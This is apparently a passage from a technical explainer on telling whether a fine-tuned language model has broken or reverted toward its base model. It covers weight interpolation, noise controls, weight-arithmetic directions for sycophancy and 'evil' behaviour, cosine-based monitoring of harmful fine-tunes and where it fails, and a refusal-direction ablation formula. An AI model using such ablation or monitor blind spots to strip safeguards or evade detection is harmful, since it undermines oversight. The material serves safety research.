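Gemma's score on ToxiGen fell from 86.4 to 58.2, losing most of its advantage, while it followed instructions almost as well as before. A model that still behaves like a helpful assistant may therefore have lost much of its safety training through a small step back towards the base model. A test for reversion should compare the fine-tuned model with these mixes on many properties, because the base model's properties may not all return at once.

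The 110% figure means that Qwen's safety score fell slightly below its base model's. All nine Qwen mixes scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model. These differences may be noise, but they don't support the paper's argument that a mix is always at least as safe as the base model.

ToxiGen may also exaggerate the change in Gemma. The base model and the three mixes closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, possibly because these models gave the same answer to every item. If so, the score is a poor measure of how toxic their own writing would be.

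Mixing weights can also damage a model, and a damaged mix doesn't show what reversion looks like. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that mixing in even a small share of the base model's weights worsened Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and severely damaged the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B. They suspect that these models had moved too far from their starting weights for averaging to work.

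### Is the model broken or reverted?

A broken model and a base model can fail the same test for different reasons. In an example from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, researchers mixed Gemma-3-12B with its base model and also enlarged the model's post-training update, which moved it further from the base.

| Test | Base model | Assistant | Post-training update × 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
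| Instruction following (IFEval) | 19.4% | 77.1% | 19.8% |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 16.3% | 55.8% | 1.4% |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Enlarging the update moved Gemma's weights further from the base model, even though its instruction following came to resemble the base model's. The model also lost most of the base model's knowledge and became even more overconfident than the assistant, whereas the base model is well calibrated.

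In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) merged models with 7 to 70 billion parameters using task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. Some merges produced localised text degeneration even when their overall performance seemed to improve. *MixCE* (2023), following Holtzman and colleagues, defines degeneration as output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops.

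Pre-trained models also repeat themselves in open-ended writing, so repetition alone does not show whether a model is broken or has reverted to its pre-trained behaviour. Telling the two apart requires comparing how often the model and the base model repeat themselves, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

Testers should also separate wrong answers from unfinished or unreadable ones. When Altaf added the real post-training update to a small Qwen base model and tested the resulting model in the base model's format, 59% of its mathematics answers reached the length limit. Of the answers it finished, 42% were right, compared with 7% to 8% for random updates of equal norm. Much of the apparent damage from the real update came from long, chatty answers. Harmon and colleagues found a similar problem in models that answered with a number when the test expected a letter, or put the answer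 inside Python code.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually count an answer as misaligned only if it is also reasonably coherent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), for instance, requires an alignment score below 30 and a coherence score above 50. This keeps gibberish from counting as harm, but it can make a broken model look safer. If 60 of 100 answers are gibberish, 10 are coherent and harmful, and 30 are coherent and harmless, the misalignment rate is 10% among all answers but 25% among coherent ones. In a scaling sweep, the rate among all answers can fall just because the model is breaking down, so it helps to report both rates.

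A further check is to compare results on individual questions, as Zhang and colleagues did for misaligned models. If the fine-tuned model and the base model each answer 40% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of questions. A reverted model should agree with its base model far more often than that, and more often than an unrelated model of similar accuracy does.

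### Replacing the direction with noise

Random updates of equal norm test whether the size of a weight change explains its effect. *DV-Lens* (2026) compared targeted weight edits with random ones that had the same norm overall and in each column. The targeted edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the random ones 3.1%. However, the paper used only one random draw per edit, so it couldn't measure how much the result varies between draws.

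*Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) averaged 20 draws in its study of models for satellite data and found almost no variation among them. It also found that random updates usually disturbed the dominant directions of the weight matrices much less than real updates of equal norm did. If noise of equal norm is harmless, the norm alone is not enough to cause the damage, but heavy disturbance of those directions could still be responsible. A useful additional test is to increase the noise until it changes ordinary answers as much as the real update does, measured by KL divergence.

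### Making a behaviour direction from opposite fine-tunes

To subtract a behaviour, one first needs a direction for it. The update from a single fine-tune is a poor choice because it also contains changes in style and format. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, address this with two opposite fine-tunes. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they instruct a model to be sycophantic and collect its answers to simple questions. They then train a copy on those answers without the instruction. A second copy learns from answers given under the opposite instruction. The behaviour direction is the difference between the two:

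w = θ₊ − θ₋ = τ₊ − τ₋

Suppose the sycophantic update is (0.5, 0.3) and the opposite one is (0.5, −0.1). Subtracting the second from the first cancels the change of 0.5 that both share and leaves w = (0, 0.4). The second fine-tune therefore acts as a control for what both fine-tunes learn, such as a common style. The cancellation is only partial if one fine-tune learns that style more strongly than the other.

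Adding or subtracting w changed sycophancy more effectively than steering the model's internal activity did, particularly on questions unlike the training data. It affected the content of answers as well as their tone. Fierro and Roger also found that a direction for "evil" behaviour carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions when they applied it to the weights rather than to the internal activity.

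In another experiment, they trained a model never to refuse GSM8K mathematics problems, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased as such problems. Adding a refusal direction to the weights worked, even though the direction was made from a narrow set of extremely harmful questions. Activation steering with the same data did not work. Mixing refusals into the training data also generalised well. They tested for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions, so the edits may have done damage that the tests missed.

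A successful edit doesn't show why the model had changed. Adding a refusal direction should increase refusals whether the model had learned to answer everything or lost part of its post-training. It is more informative to remove only what the fine-tune itself added along w:

τ_edited = τ − [(τ · w) / ‖w‖²] w

For τ = (0.5, 0.3) and w = (0, 0.4), removing the part of τ that lies along w leaves (0.5, 0). If the unwanted behaviour then disappears, but remains when a random part of equal length is removed instead, the fine-tune probably caused it by moving the weights along w. If the behaviour disappears only after subtracting a much larger multiple of w, the edit may be adding the opposite behaviour instead of removing the cause.

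One should also check the cosine similarity between w and the direction from the assistant back to the base model. If it is high, removing w could undo either newly learned harmful behaviour or a partial return to the base model.

### Using cosines to detect harmful fine-tunes

The same directions can also be used to monitor fine-tuning. Fierro and Roger measured the cosine similarity between an "evil" direction and the weight updates from fine-tuning on emergent-misalignment data and on control data. Harmful fine-tunes generally had higher similarity, so they could usually be identified without finding a prompt that made the model misbehave.

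In the two-weight example, an update of (0.5, 0.3) has a cosine of 0.51 with w, and a control update of (0.5, −0.1) has a cosine of −0.20. Comparing the two updates directly gives a cosine of 0.74, which would make the control look harmful. Subtracting the opposite fine-tune avoids this false alarm.

Fierro and Roger made some of their "evil" directions from emergent-misalignment datasets and others from personality questions. The directions made from personality questions are a stricter test because they rely less on similarity between the training datasets. A few fine-tunes did not fit the pattern, and the researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

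Cosines can also miss harm when most of the update is harmless learning. Suppose an update moves 0.1 along the harmful direction, w, and 1 in a perpendicular, harmless direction. Its cosine with w is about 0.10. If the harmless part doubles, the cosine falls to 0.05, although the harmful part is unchanged. Reporting the distance moved along w as well as the cosine would show that the harmful part had not shrunk. A single direction may also miss other kinds of misalignment. For example, the activation direction for misalignment from insecure code was nearly perpendicular to the one from medical advice.

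An alternative to editing the weights is to monitor the model's internal activity. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven activation directions while fine-tuning four models. On 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. The monitors may need recalibrating for other training set-ups.

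### When the model finds another route

Blocking a direction in the weights does not always prevent the behaviour linked to it. When Nadaf removed the reckless-character directions from a model's activity during harmful fine-tuning, broad misalignment disappeared. Removing the same directions from the gradients of the matrices that write to that activity had almost no effect. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the removal. This is probably because the matrices could already produce the reckless pattern, and training only had to change their inputs. The failed weight edit therefore doesn't show that the directions were irrelevant.

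Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied the reverse case, in which a behaviour returns after an edit has removed it. They edited five assistants by removing a refusal direction d from the output of each relevant weight matrix W:

W_edited = W − a · d dᵀW

where a sets the strength of the edit, with full removal at a = 1. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. After 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on OpenOrca, an instruction dataset, it rose to 61%. But training had restored only 0.4% of what the edit removed, on average. In this experiment the researchers knew exactly which weight change had removed the refusals, so it is good evidence that behaviour can return without the weights moving back.

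It is less clear whether the models recovered their old refusal behaviour or learned it again. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals. Repeating the fine-tuning without those examples would show whether the refusals still return.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant on harmless customer-service chats, and the assistant's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 95% to 60%. The company then runs a scaling sweep, an interpolation sweep and two noise replacements. It also records how often the assistant continues a prompt instead of answering it, as its base model tends to do. All the numbers are invented.

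| Model | Harmful requests refused | Coherent answers | Prompts continued | Mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 95% | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| Update × −1 | 97% | 98% | 0% | 69% |
| Update × 0.5 | 84% | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| Update × 1 (fine-tuned model) | 60% | 98% | 1% | 68% |
| Update × 2 | 15% | 93% | 2% | 62% |
| Update × 4 | 4% | 30% | 5% | 6% |
| Assistant moved 10% towards base | 82% | 99% | 3% | 70% |
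| Assistant moved 25% towards base | 60% | 97% | 15% | 66% |
| Noise with equal norm | 94% | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| Noise with equal KL | 91% | 96% | 0% | 64% |

Scaling the update to four times its normal size makes most of the model's answers incoherent, so the low refusal rate there is not evidence of willingness to help with harmful requests. At twice the normal size, the model is still mostly coherent and refuses much less, which confirms that the update makes it more compliant.

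The update's effect on refusal depends on its direction, and size alone explains it poorly. Adding noise barely changes refusal, whether the noise matches the update's norm or its effect on ordinary answers. Reversing the update slightly increases refusal.

A general return to the base model is also unlikely. The mix that matches the fine-tuned model's 60% refusal rate continues 15% of prompts instead of answering them, while the fine-tuned model continues only 1%. But the fine-tuned model may have reverted only in how it handles harmful requests. The customer-service chats could have preserved its chat behaviour, and the Gemma mixes show that safety scores can fall well before instruction following does.

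That leaves three possibilities: the chats taught the model to answer everything, the new update interfered with its refusal training, or the model partly reverted on harmful requests. To narrow them down, the company could add the same update to the base model and compare the log-probability of a helpful answer with that of a refusal. Refusal rates would be less useful because the base model rarely refuses.

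Suppose adding the update to the assistant shifts this difference by 3 towards the helpful answer. If adding it to the base model causes a similar shift, the update probably contains a learned tendency to answer. If the shift in the base model is only 0.2, the effect depends on post-training, which makes interference more likely. Partial reversion would still be possible, because disrupting the refusal training could make the assistant respond to harmful requests as its base model did. Comparing the updated assistant's answers to those requests with the base model's would test this.
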